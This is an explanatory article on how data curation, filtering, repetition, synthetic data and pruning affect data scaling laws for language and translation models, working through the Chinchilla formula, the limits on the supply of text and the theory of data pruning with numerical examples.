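# How data curation and synthetic data change data scaling laws

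## What a data scaling law says

A data scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a machine-learning model's error from the amount of its training data, usually with the model's size as a second input. The best-known examples describe large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Their error follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in data removes the same fraction of the error that more data could still remove. Developers use this pattern to decide how large a model to build and how much text to gather. The usual formulas assume a uniform, unlimited supply of text, but developers discard much of what they collect, train on some of it several times, and add text written by other models. Any of these practices could change how fast error falls, and researchers disagree about how much.

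### The quantities involved

A language model processes text as *tokens*, short strings that are often a whole word and sometimes a piece of one. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) uses the rule of thumb that an English token averages about 0.8 words. A model's *parameters* are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, step by step, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text.

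*Loss* measures a model's error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Researchers average it over many tokens and state it in nats. At a loss of 2 nats, a model is about as uncertain as a person guessing among seven equally likely tokens. *Training loss* is the average over the text the model is learning from, and *held-out loss* is the average over text that developers keep out of training. Held-out loss matters more because a model can lower its training loss by memorising. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, kept back about 660 million tokens of a 23-billion-token corpus to measure held-out loss.

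Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. The field's rule of thumb for estimating it comes from Kaplan and colleagues. Running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about C = 6ND FLOPs. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) checked this rule against a fuller count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than about 10 per cent.

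### The Chinchilla formula

The same paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, is the source of the most widely used data scaling law. It goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model that they built to test it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, and E, A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. E is the *floor*, the loss that remains because even an ideal predictor could not always know the next word. The parameter term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from a model too small to represent every pattern in the text. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The *exponent* β sets how fast the loss falls as data grows, and the *coefficient* B scales the whole data term.

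An example needs actual constants, and the ones that Hoffmann and colleagues printed contain an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a figure in the paper and found that the printed formula did not fit them. The fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also inflated the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Their own fit is

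L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

At 10 billion tokens, D^0.3658 is 10^3.658, or about 4,550, so the data term is 2085.43/4,550 = 0.458 nats. At 100 billion tokens, D^0.3658 is about 10,560 and the data term is 0.197 nats. Each tenfold increase in text removes 57 per cent of the remaining data term. The increase from 10 to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.261 nats, the next tenfold increase by 0.112 and the one after that by 0.048. Halving the data term always takes 6.7 times as much text. In a model with one billion parameters, whose parameter term is 0.357, going from 10 to 100 billion tokens lowers the total loss from 2.63 to 2.37, or by about a tenth.

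The constants are specific to the corpus and training setup. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refits the formula on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, with the two exponents constrained to be equal. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fits the same formula to models of 14 to 600 million parameters trained on a newer corpus, Dolma-3.

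| Fit | Training text | β | Data term at 10 billion tokens | Data term at 100 billion tokens | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | MassiveText | 0.285 | 0.581 | 0.302 | 48% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | MassiveText | 0.366 | 0.458 | 0.197 | 57% |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | C4 | 0.353 | 0.443 | 0.196 | 56% |
| Qin and colleagues | Dolma-3 | 0.435 | 0.741 | 0.272 | 63% |

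Loss levels on different corpora aren't comparable, so only the last column can be compared across rows. Differences in that column can't be attributed to the text alone, because the model sizes and fitting methods also changed. The first two rows describe the same experiments. A larger coefficient with a steeper exponent can give almost the same curve over the range of the runs, so both are hard to estimate precisely. Besiroglu and colleagues, for example, report a standard error of 1,293 on their B of 2,085. This uncertainty makes it harder to show that better data has changed an exponent.

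### Choosing model size and data together

A developer with a fixed budget C can afford many combinations of N and D, as long as 6ND comes to C. The combination with the lowest predicted loss is *compute-optimal*. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero along the line of constant cost gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

so that at the optimum the parameter term and the data term, each multiplied by its own exponent, are equal. It follows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). Since α and β come out nearly equal in practice, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out, this power is close to zero and the ratio hardly moves. It stays near 20 tokens per parameter.

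This figure replaced earlier advice that turned out to be wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows power laws in model size, data and compute, in some cases over more than six orders of magnitude. They concluded that extra compute should go mostly into larger models. With ten times the compute, developers were to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

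Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for roughly 3.2 times as much of each. They attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made during training, which developers normally lower as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their runs. Loss is higher partway through a long schedule than at the end of a shorter one, so their method made training on less data look worse than it was.

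To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. In the corrected formula, Gopher's parameter term is 0.050 and its data term is 0.132, so most of its avoidable loss came from too little text. Chinchilla's terms are 0.081 and 0.075, close to the optimal balance, and its predicted total loss is 1.974, compared with 2.000 for Gopher. The predicted improvement is small, but Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0. Some of the difference may be due to other changes, such as a different optimiser, and Hoffmann and colleagues noted that they had only these two large-scale runs to compare.

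Developers still train a grid of small models on varying amounts of data, fit the five constants, and extrapolate to their intended budget before committing the compute. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) describes a recent version in which the grid also varies the training settings and only the best run for each pair of N and D enters the fit. The extrapolation is better at ranking allocations than at predicting the loss itself. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula fit the full original Chinchilla data well, but when fitted only to the lower-compute runs, it predicted the losses of the higher-compute runs less accurately as the gap in compute widened.

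Many developers also deliberately depart from the optimum. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run afterwards, so a company that expects heavy use will accept a somewhat higher loss for the same training compute. This is called *overtraining*. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters was trained at about ten times the Chinchilla ratio. Overtraining makes the supply of text a tighter limit than the formula alone suggests.

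### Fresh and uniform data

The Chinchilla formula describes data only by its size, D. That is reasonable under two conditions. First, the tokens must be *fresh*, meaning that the model trains on each one only once. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the data term for a single pass, and they could use training loss to estimate held-out loss because every token was new to the model. Qin and colleagues call this the data-abundance assumption, that more unseen text is always available as compute grows. Second, the data must be *uniform*. A run of 500 billion tokens has to draw on the same mixture as a run of 5 billion, so that any billion tokens are as useful as any other billion.

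Real corpora meet neither condition, and even Chinchilla's did not fully meet them. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the mixture by hand, with 30 per cent books and 1 per cent Wikipedia. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens took 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but covered only 13 per cent of the available code. Such departures have since become routine. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines that filter web text aggressively and then give the best subsets extra weight, so the same documents are repeated.

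The *pool* is all the data available before selection, and the *kept set* is what remains afterwards. Four practices account for most of the departures from data scaling laws. In *data pruning*, developers rank individual examples by a score, such as how difficult each is for a model, and train on only part of the ranking. A *quality filter* is a rule or classifier that removes poor documents from the pool. *Repetition* means training for several *epochs*, or full passes over the data. *Synthetic data* is training data that a model has produced, either from scratch or by restating an existing document.

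Pruning and filtering violate the assumption of uniformity, since a token in the kept set is no longer a random draw from the pool. Repetition violates the assumption of freshness. Model-written text is harder to classify. Its wording may be new, but Qin and colleagues group paraphrases with repeats as *derived* tokens because both come from the same original documents. They treat the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one as something to measure.

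### How much human text there is

This matters mainly because fresh text is limited. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, balanced scaling would require about 2.2 times as much text each year, the square root of five. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets have grown faster than this, by a factor of 3.7 a year, which is consistent with developers overtraining their models.

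The supply of text grows far more slowly. The standard estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). The revised version estimates that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, and grows by at most about 10 per cent a year. Common Crawl, the free archive from which most open datasets derive, holds about 130 trillion. After adjusting for poor text and repetition, Villalobos and colleagues estimate a usable stock of around 300 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three. At the growth rates they project, a single training run would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, or about a year sooner if developers overtrain fivefold. For scale, a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4, would need about 41 trillion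 tokens.

The original 2022 forecast had high-quality text running out by 2024. Two findings account for most of the later revision. Carefully filtered web pages train models at least as well as hand-picked books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text about fivefold. Models can also train on the same text for several epochs without much harm, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. Together, these findings raised the estimate by a factor of 10 to 25, so the estimated supply depends heavily on how well filtering and repetition work.

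## Exponent, coefficient and floor: how better data can change the curve

A claim that better data improves scaling can refer to four different changes. A lower coefficient shrinks the data term by the same fraction at every amount of data. A steeper exponent makes each doubling of the data remove a larger fraction of that term. A lower floor reduces the loss by the same number of nats at every corpus size. The fourth change is in how the horizontal axis is measured. A developer who counts only the data kept after selection, or leaves out the compute spent on selecting it, can draw a better-looking curve from the same results. Distinguishing a lower coefficient from a steeper exponent is important for forecasting, because the first is equivalent to having a constant multiple of the data, while the multiple for the second keeps growing as data is added.

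### What each change is worth

A lower coefficient is easiest to understand as a gain in *effective data*, the amount of fresh data that would give the same loss as the data used. If curation makes every token as useful as two ordinary ones, the data term falls from B/D^β to B/(2D)^β. With β = 0.28, the rounded value Hoffmann and colleagues reported, the term shrinks by about 18 per cent (2^−0.28 ≈ 0.824), whether D is one billion tokens or ten trillion.

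Now suppose that curation raises β from 0.28 to 0.35, and that both curves start from the same loss. If the curated corpus grows by a factor of k, the ordinary corpus must grow by a factor of mk to reach the same loss, where (mk)^0.28 = k^0.35, so m = k^0.25. The ordinary corpus therefore needs 1.8 times as much data as the curated one after a tenfold increase, 3.2 times as much after a hundredfold increase and 10 times as much after a ten-thousandfold increase.

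The table shows the effect of the changes on an invented corpus with a data term of 0.5 nats at one billion tokens. The changes are sized so that they all give the same loss at 10 billion tokens. All figures are in nats above the original floor.

| Change | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion | 100 billion | 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0.28) | 0.500 | 0.262 | 0.138 | 0.038 |
| Lower coefficient (each token worth 1.8) | 0.426 | 0.223 | 0.117 | 0.032 |
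| Steeper exponent (β = 0.35) | 0.500 | 0.223 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Floor lower by 0.039 nats | 0.461 | 0.223 | 0.099 | −0.001 |

### Why short runs confuse them

A developer who tested the curated corpus only at 10 billion tokens could not tell whether curation had lowered the coefficient, steepened the exponent or lowered the floor. Adding a run at 100 billion tokens would help distinguish the lower coefficient from the steeper exponent, because their predicted losses differ there by 0.017 nats. The predicted losses for the steeper exponent and the lower floor would still differ by only about 0.001 nats.

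In practice the confusion is worse, because researchers estimate the floor along with the coefficient and the exponent, and the errors can offset one another. For example, one curve in the table has an exponent of 0.35. A formula with the old exponent of 0.28, a coefficient 10 per cent higher than the original and a floor 0.06 nats lower stays within about 0.01 nats of that curve from 1 to 100 billion tokens, a gap that ordinary variation between training runs can hide. At 10 trillion tokens the two forecasts differ by 0.038 nats, nearly twice the remaining data term.

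Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving the floor out of the fit can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. The error is larger in the earlier example of a one-billion-parameter model, where going from 10 to 100 billion tokens lowered the total loss from 2.63 to 2.37. A pure power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.045, although the exponent in the data term is 0.366. Comparisons of exponents between corpora therefore have to treat the floor the same way in each fit.

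### What the horizontal axis counts

Suppose a filter keeps a quarter of the pool, and each kept token is worth two ordinary ones. The data term is then 18 per cent lower when plotted against kept tokens, but 21 per cent higher when plotted against the pool, because the kept tokens are together worth only half the pool. Kept tokens are the better measure for a developer who is short of compute, since training compute depends on the number of tokens processed, while the pool is the better measure for one who is running out of text.

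The slope can also change depending on whether loss is plotted against the size of the original pool or the number of tokens kept. Suppose a developer keeps half of a pool of 10 billion tokens, a quarter of a pool of 100 billion and an eighth of a pool of one trillion, and each kept set trains a model exactly as well as its whole pool would. Each tenfold increase in the pool then brings only a fivefold increase in kept tokens, so an exponent of 0.28 measured against pool size becomes 0.40 measured against kept tokens. The developer has saved training compute but has not reached a lower loss from any of the pools.

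Selecting data also takes compute. Scoring a token with a model takes about a third as much compute as training the same model on it. If the scoring model is as large as the model being trained and the developer keeps a tenth of the pool, scoring takes 3.3 times as much compute as training. Developers can reduce this by using much smaller scoring models, or spread it over many models trained on the same selected data. A curve that leaves out scoring compute applies only to developers who get the data already selected.

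### Why the exponent might depend on the data

Curation can change the exponent only if the exponent depends on the text. One popular explanation starts from the observation that a few facts and skills come up constantly in text, while a very large number come up rarely. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) turn this observation into a derivation. They rank the patterns a model could learn by frequency and assume that the frequency of the pattern at rank k is proportional to k^−a, with a greater than 1. This distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the rare patterns together make up a substantial share of the text.

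In D examples, the pattern at rank k turns up about D·k^−a times, leaving aside a constant. If a model learns a pattern once it has seen it, learning reaches down to the rank where that number is about one, which is proportional to D^(1/a). The loss that remains is the combined frequency of all the patterns below that rank. Adding up k^−a from rank K onwards gives a total proportional to K^−(a−1). Substituting D^(1/a) for K, the reducible loss is proportional to

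D^−(a−1)/a

so the data exponent is (a − 1)/a. If a is 1.5, the exponent is one third. A thousandfold increase in data then takes the model 100 times further down the ranking and cuts the reducible loss tenfold. An exponent of 0.28 corresponds to a = 1.39, and an exponent of 0.35 to a = 1.54.

The model also implies that many improvements in data should not change the exponent. If a language model has to see a pattern m times before learning it, this is equivalent to dividing D by m, which changes only the coefficient. Cleaner examples that reduce m would therefore lower the coefficient. The exponent would change only if rare patterns became more or less frequent relative to common ones. If the training text omitted the rarest patterns, some loss would remain at any D. The same idea appears in the theory of model collapse.

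Zou and colleagues tested the formula on a small artificial task. A two-layer network learned to copy 1,000 distinct tokens, whose frequencies followed the assumed distribution, from samples of 1,000 to 100,000. For a = 1.3, the predicted exponent was 0.231 and the measured exponent was 0.240. For a = 2.1, the prediction was 0.524 and the measurement was 0.550. Across five values of a, the average error was about 0.015, and every measured exponent was slightly above the prediction. The task was designed so that learning to copy one token did not depend on any other, which is the theory's main assumption. The experiment therefore confirms the derivation, but it is not evidence that natural language works this way.

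Evidence also suggests that a power law doesn't require heavy tails. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict random walks on a randomly connected graph of about 8,000 points. No point or connection was much more common than the others, yet loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75. A simpler explanation may be that random errors average out as data grows. For a learner that only counts how often each step occurs, this makes estimation error proportional to 1/D, even without rare facts.

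The same researchers then trained models on progressively simpler text: educational web pages, text sampled from small language models, and finally text in which each token depended only on the one before. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text got simpler, but the data exponent stayed near 0.5. If a heavy tail of rare facts set the data exponent, we might expect such drastic simplification to change it. However, the models had only two layers, and the simplest text still had the very uneven word frequencies of real language.

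### Noise, filtering and machine translation

Machine translation provides the most direct measurements of how data quality affects the curve. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained translation models on between 500,000 and 512 million sentence pairs, mostly English and German. They produced 20 curves with 10 dataset sizes each, and fitted

L(D) = K(1/D + C)^p

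where D is in millions of pairs, K is the coefficient, p is the exponent and C depends on the model's capacity. While D is small, the loss falls as D^−p. As D grows, the curve levels off at K·C^p. For a model of fixed size, this limit combines the floor with the parameter term.

The filtering experiment started with about 750 million noisy pairs from ParaCrawl, a public collection of translated web pages. One filter, Bicleaner, kept about 300 million of them. Another, contrastive data selection, kept the half that scored highest under a model tuned on trusted translations relative to a model trained on noisy ones. A single exponent of 0.278 fitted the unfiltered curve and both filtered ones. The coefficient fell from 2.50 without filtering to 2.24 with contrastive selection and 2.13 with Bicleaner. All three curves levelled off at nearly the same loss, 0.98 to 0.99.

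When two curves share an exponent, the worse corpus needs a constant factor more data, (K₁/K₂)^(1/p), to match the better one. The fitted constants imply that one contrastively selected pair was equivalent to 1.5 unfiltered pairs, and one Bicleaner pair to 1.8. However, the filters took 2 and 2.5 pairs from the pool, respectively, for every pair they kept. Both filters therefore reduced the training needed for a given loss but got less out of the pool as a whole.

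Bansal and colleagues also damaged a clean corpus by randomly altering characters, deleting words and mismatching sentences. The noise left the exponent nearly unchanged, and a single value of 0.296 fitted the clean corpus, the version with damaged source sentences and the version with damaged translations. But the limits were 0.87 for clean data, 1.00 with noise in the source and 1.98 with noise in the translations, so more data of the same kind would not have repaired the harm. All of these runs used one model size, so a larger model might have done better.

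Synthetic data, by contrast, lowered the exponent. In *back-translation*, a model translates real sentences in the target language into the source language to create training pairs. Bansal and colleagues used the German half of their original corpus and generated the English half with four models of different sizes. The exponent was about 0.27 for human translations and just under 0.20 for back-translations. At those values, as long as data is the limiting factor, matching the gain from ten times as many human-translated pairs takes about 24 times as many back-translated pairs. A larger generator improved the coefficient and the limit but did not change the exponent.

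The likely reason is that a generator's errors are systematic. A model can learn to ignore random typing errors because correct examples outnumber them, but if a generator always mistranslates the same word, every further example of that word repeats the mistake.

These exponents are reported to three decimal places but are less certain than that. Bansal and colleagues imposed a common exponent within each group of corpora and judged that it fitted well, which is a weaker test than estimating each exponent separately. According to the fitted constants, the filtering curves bend at roughly 16 to 29 million pairs. The smallest dataset had one million pairs, so the range that mainly determines the exponent, from there to the bend, covers less than one and a half orders of magnitude. The exponent drops substantially for back-translation, but the limit also rises, and a higher limit can be hard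 to distinguish from a shallower slope when the curve covers a short range.

### A single number for quality

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, build the idea of a pure coefficient change into the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D, Q) = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ)

Q is the quality of the corpus, from just above 0 to 1, and γ measures how sensitive the loss is to Q. In the experiments, Q is the share of examples left undamaged. The researchers ran 63 training runs for each of two tasks, covering three dataset sizes, seven noise levels and three repeats. For language modelling, they used 100 million to 10 billion tokens of C4 and damaged examples by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. For translation, they used 500,000 to 2 million pairs and damaged examples by blanking out half the tokens in each.

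Subramanyam and colleagues fitted a γ of 0.40 for language modelling and 0.17 for translation. If half the examples are damaged, the data term rises by 32 per cent in the first task and 13 per cent in the second. In their formula γ acts on the loss term, so the equivalent amount of clean data is D·Q^(γ/β). For language modelling, the fitted β of 0.396 makes the power γ/β 1.01. A corpus with half its examples damaged is then worth almost exactly as much as a clean corpus half its size, so the damaged examples add almost nothing. In translation the power is 0.69, and a half-damaged corpus is worth as much as a clean one about 62 per cent of its size. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from γ being below 1 that effective data declines more slowly than quality, but this doesn't follow for language modelling, where γ/β is about 1.

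The formula assumes that quality changes neither the exponent nor the floor. Subramanyam and colleagues plotted the extra loss from noise against Q^−γ − 1 and found nearly straight lines through zero, as the formula predicts. This supports the formula over the range they tested, but that range was only fourfold for translation, and random damage is the kind least likely to change an exponent. Real filters remove spam, repetition and whole topics, and a single value of Q may not describe all of these changes.

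### When lost information raises the floor

Some damage destroys information that more data cannot bring back. If a hospital's software replaced every drug dose with the word "number", no quantity of its records would teach a model to predict an outcome that depends on the dose. Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, add this to the formula by letting lost information raise both the coefficient and the floor:

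L = A/N^α + (B/D^β)·ρ^−ν + E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ

Here ρ is the share of the input's information about the answer that survives, and ν, κ and μ are fitted constants. The argument for the higher floor is sound. The lowest possible loss is the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the input is known, and destroying some of the input's information about the answer raises that uncertainty by the same amount. But the argument only covers models that receive damaged inputs in use as well as in training. The limit is different for a model that learns from noisy text and then works on clean text.

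The measurements are harder to interpret than the argument. Han and colleagues added noise to the vital signs of hospital patients and trained models to predict which patients would die. The fitted floor was about 1.5 on clean data. With ρ at 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, the main results list floors of 2.65, 3.78 and 5.14, while the appendix gives 2.36, 3.38 and 4.15 for the same experiments. Both sets rise as ρ falls, but all of these floors, including the one for clean data, are too high to be an ordinary per-patient loss in nats, since a model that always gave death and survival equal probability would have a loss of 0.69.

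The fitted exponent also appeared to fall, from 0.32 on clean data to 0.19 with the heaviest noise, even though β is the same for every value of ρ in Han and colleagues' formula. When they calculated losses from that formula and fitted the ordinary Chinchilla formula to them, they got an exponent of 0.18. They note that such an exponent depends on the fitting method. Most of the apparent fall could therefore come from the fitting procedure. This is a good reason to distrust a changed exponent from any study that lets the floor and coefficient vary at the same time.

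### Comparing losses on a common test

The loss also depends on the text used to measure it, because repetitive text is easier to predict than varied text, whatever the model has learned. When Subramanyam and colleagues tested the same language models on a different collection of text, the fitted floor rose from 3.44 to 4.54 nats, but the exponent hardly changed. When Han and colleagues merged tokens into fewer types, the measured loss also changed, falling because there was less to predict.

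A developer who filters a corpus and sets aside part of the result as a test therefore changes the test along with the training data, which can be misleading. In the heavy-tailed model, suppose the original text has a = 1.39, for an exponent of 0.28, and a filter removes enough unusual material to raise a to 1.54. The exponent rises to 0.35 on held-out filtered text but falls to 0.39/1.54, or 0.25, on the original text, because rare patterns are now less frequent in the training data but just as frequent in the test. To improve the exponent on the original text, a curator would have to make rare patterns more frequent in training.

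Comparing two corpora thus requires testing the models trained on each with the same held-out set, tokenised in the same way. The choice of set can bias the comparison. Held-out text from the raw pool contains the advertisements and broken pages that a filter removes, so it penalises a model for failing to predict unwanted text. A small set of polished articles favours filters that select polished articles. Bansal and colleagues found similar exponents on test sets from the web, news, patents and Wikipedia, which suggests that the choice of test set may affect the exponent less than the level of the loss. However, they compared models trained on the same corpus, and a filter that removes whole subjects could affect results on each test set differently.

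## Data pruning and the claim of faster-than-power-law improvement

The filters that Bansal and colleagues tested on translation data lowered the coefficient of the scaling law but did not change its exponent. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) makes a much bolder claim, that choosing examples well enough can make error fall faster than a power law. It derives an exponential law for a simple classifier and reports signs of it in image recognition. Under an exponential law, the error falls by the same fraction each time a fixed number of examples is added, whereas under a power law the same fractional drop takes a tenfold increase in the data. The derivation holds for that classifier, but it counts only the examples kept after pruning, and the exponential continues indefinitely only if the model used to score the examples already matches the correct classifier.

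### The argument

The argument for data pruning starts from the redundancy of large datasets. Cutting a classifier's error from 3 to 2 per cent can take ten times as much data, which suggests that most of the added examples repeat what the model has already learned. If a score could identify the informative examples, a developer could train on those alone. A larger pool contains more redundant examples but also more of the rare informative ones, so the developer can discard a larger share of the pool as it grows. Every example kept then remains useful, however large the kept set becomes, and the error can fall exponentially with the size of that set.

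Data redundancy is the least controversial part of the argument. It is easier to dispute the assumptions that a score can identify the informative examples and that the developer can keep enlarging the pool.

### Teacher, student and probe

Sorscher and colleagues worked out the argument for the *perceptron*, one of the simplest trainable classifiers. A perceptron multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the sum is positive and no otherwise. Its weights define a flat boundary between the inputs it accepts and rejects. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random inputs, and another, the student, learns from these labels. The student's test error is the angle between the two sets of weights divided by 180 degrees, so a student 18 degrees away from the teacher is wrong on 10 per cent of new inputs.

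For a student with N weights and D random examples, the error is proportional to N/D once D is large. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, far steeper than the power laws in language modelling. The error has no floor above zero, because the teacher's labels are always correct.

Pruning adds a third perceptron, the *probe*, which in practice is a model trained briefly on the pool. An example's *margin* is its distance from the probe's boundary, and examples with smaller margins are harder. The developer keeps the fraction f of the pool with the smallest margins and trains a new student on it from scratch. For the theory, Sorscher and colleagues replaced the trained probe with a random one at a chosen angle to the teacher, with perfect scores at an angle of zero. They calculated the student's error with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random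 datasets, and their curves closely matched simulations with 200 weights.

### Information per example

The exponential improvement comes from the information in each kept example. A new example rules out some of the students that agree with every label so far, and its information, in nats, is the resulting fall in the logarithm of their volume. With random examples, this gain shrinks in proportion to N/D, because students that are nearly right already agree on most new inputs. With perfect scores and ever stricter pruning of ever larger pools, the gain approaches 1 nat per example, so each example divides the remaining volume by about 2.7.

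A rough calculation connects this to the error. Students can differ from the teacher in about N independent directions, so the volume of those with an error up to ε is proportional to ε^N. If each of D examples divides the volume by e, then ε^N is proportional to e^(−D), and

ε ∝ e^(−D/N)

Every N examples added to the kept set cut the error by a factor of 2.7. For random examples, the shrinking gains add up to N·ln D, so ε^N is proportional to D^(−N) and ε is proportional to 1/D, which is the ordinary power law.

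A yes-or-no label can convey at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the rest of the one nat has to come from the selection. Examples picked because they lie next to the teacher's boundary reveal where it is. Sorscher and colleagues note that this extra information makes the error fall even faster than exponentially. They also show that, with an unlimited pool and a perfect score, the ideal selection would let the student recover the teacher exactly from any number of examples per weight. They dismiss this as having no practical consequence, but it shows how much the scorer contributes, since a probe at an angle of zero to the teacher has already solved the task that the student is about to learn.

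### Easy examples for small pools, hard ones for large

In the perceptron theory, keeping the hard examples does worse than random choice when data is scarce, and it is better to keep the easy ones. The student can learn roughly where the boundary is from easy examples. Hard examples help it locate the boundary more precisely, but a student that has only a few of them overfits. As data becomes more plentiful, the best choice shifts from easy examples to intermediate ones and then to hard ones.

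Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pruned subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Earlier pruning studies probably missed the switch because they started from large datasets. Developers who tune a pruning rule on a small pool of data may therefore choose the opposite of the rule that works best on the full pool.

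### Kept examples and collected examples

In the theory, if a developer always keeps the same fraction of the data, the error at first falls exponentially as the kept set grows, but then settles into a power law with an exponent of 1, whatever the fraction. When the pool is large, keeping hard examples still gives a lower error than keeping the same number of random ones, so the lasting benefit is a lower coefficient. To keep the error falling exponentially, the developer must discard a growing share of a growing pool.

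A student with error ε disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of random examples, so only about that fraction of the pool can still correct it. Finding D useful examples therefore takes a pool of roughly D/ε examples, which grows faster than D as the error falls. The table applies this estimate to the exponential law, with all constants set to 1.

| Kept examples per weight | Error, and share of the pool kept | Pool examples per weight |
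|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 15 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 218 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 2,420 |
| 8 | 0.034% | 23,800 |

Going from four to eight kept examples per weight cuts the error 55-fold but requires a pool 109 times larger. The error therefore still falls roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the pool, as it does without pruning.

Pruning can still save a great deal of training compute, and it also reduces labelling for developers who can score examples before labelling them. The exponential improvement is little help to a developer who is running out of text, because achieving it uses up the pool of data at least as fast as ordinary training would.

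### What happens when the score is imperfect

In practice, the probe differs from the teacher by some angle θ. At 10 degrees it misclassifies 5.6 per cent of inputs, and at 20 degrees 11 per cent. It also ranks examples by their distance from its own boundary, so stricter pruning keeps examples that are closer to that boundary. But their average squared distance from the teacher's boundary approaches sin²θ rather than zero, with distances measured in standard deviations of the inputs.

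Sorscher and colleagues use this to estimate how far a dataset can be pruned before further pruning stops helping. At 10 degrees, sin²θ is 0.030, and the central slice of a bell curve with that average squared distance from the centre contains 24 per cent of the examples. At 20 degrees, sin²θ is 0.117 and the slice contains 46 per cent. At large scale, pruning below these shares of the pool does not reduce error further, and the improvement changes from exponential to a power law.

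The same equation puts the limit at about 12 per cent for an angle of 5 degrees. For small angles the limit is proportional to the angle, so a developer who wants to keep half as large a fraction of the data needs a probe with half the error. The scores therefore have to become more accurate as the models they help to train improve. Using each finished model as the probe for the next might achieve this, but the formulas take the probe's angle as given and do not cover this process.

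An experiment on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, is consistent with this part of the theory. With a probe trained for only 4 epochs, no combination of pool size and kept fraction brought the error below a certain power law, but with a probe trained for 40 epochs, the error did fall below it.

### The evidence from image recognition

To test the main prediction, Sorscher and colleagues trained networks from scratch on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They varied the size of the pool and the fraction kept, then plotted the lowest error for each number of examples kept. On all three datasets, this curve fell faster than a power law when the pool was large and they pruned it heavily. They made the most careful comparison on SVHN, where they trained 300 additional models close to the curve and found that an exponential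 fitted it much better than a power law.

These results show that pruning can steepen the curve over the range tested. They are weaker evidence that the decline is exponential and will continue. In the theory, the decline starts out exponential even when the score is imperfect or the kept fraction is fixed, so a short run of exponential improvement could still be followed by a power law. The pools could not grow beyond the existing datasets, which prevented a test at larger scale.

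The error floor subtracted from a curve also affects its shape. In their main SVHN plot, Sorscher and colleagues subtracted a constant error of 1.1 per cent from every curve. A measured error of 1.3 per cent then becomes 0.2 percentage points, but would become 0.3 with a floor of 1.0 per cent. Near the floor, this difference can turn a straight line on logarithmic axes into a curve. On ImageNet, the departure from a power law was clearest with the best pruning score and weaker with others.

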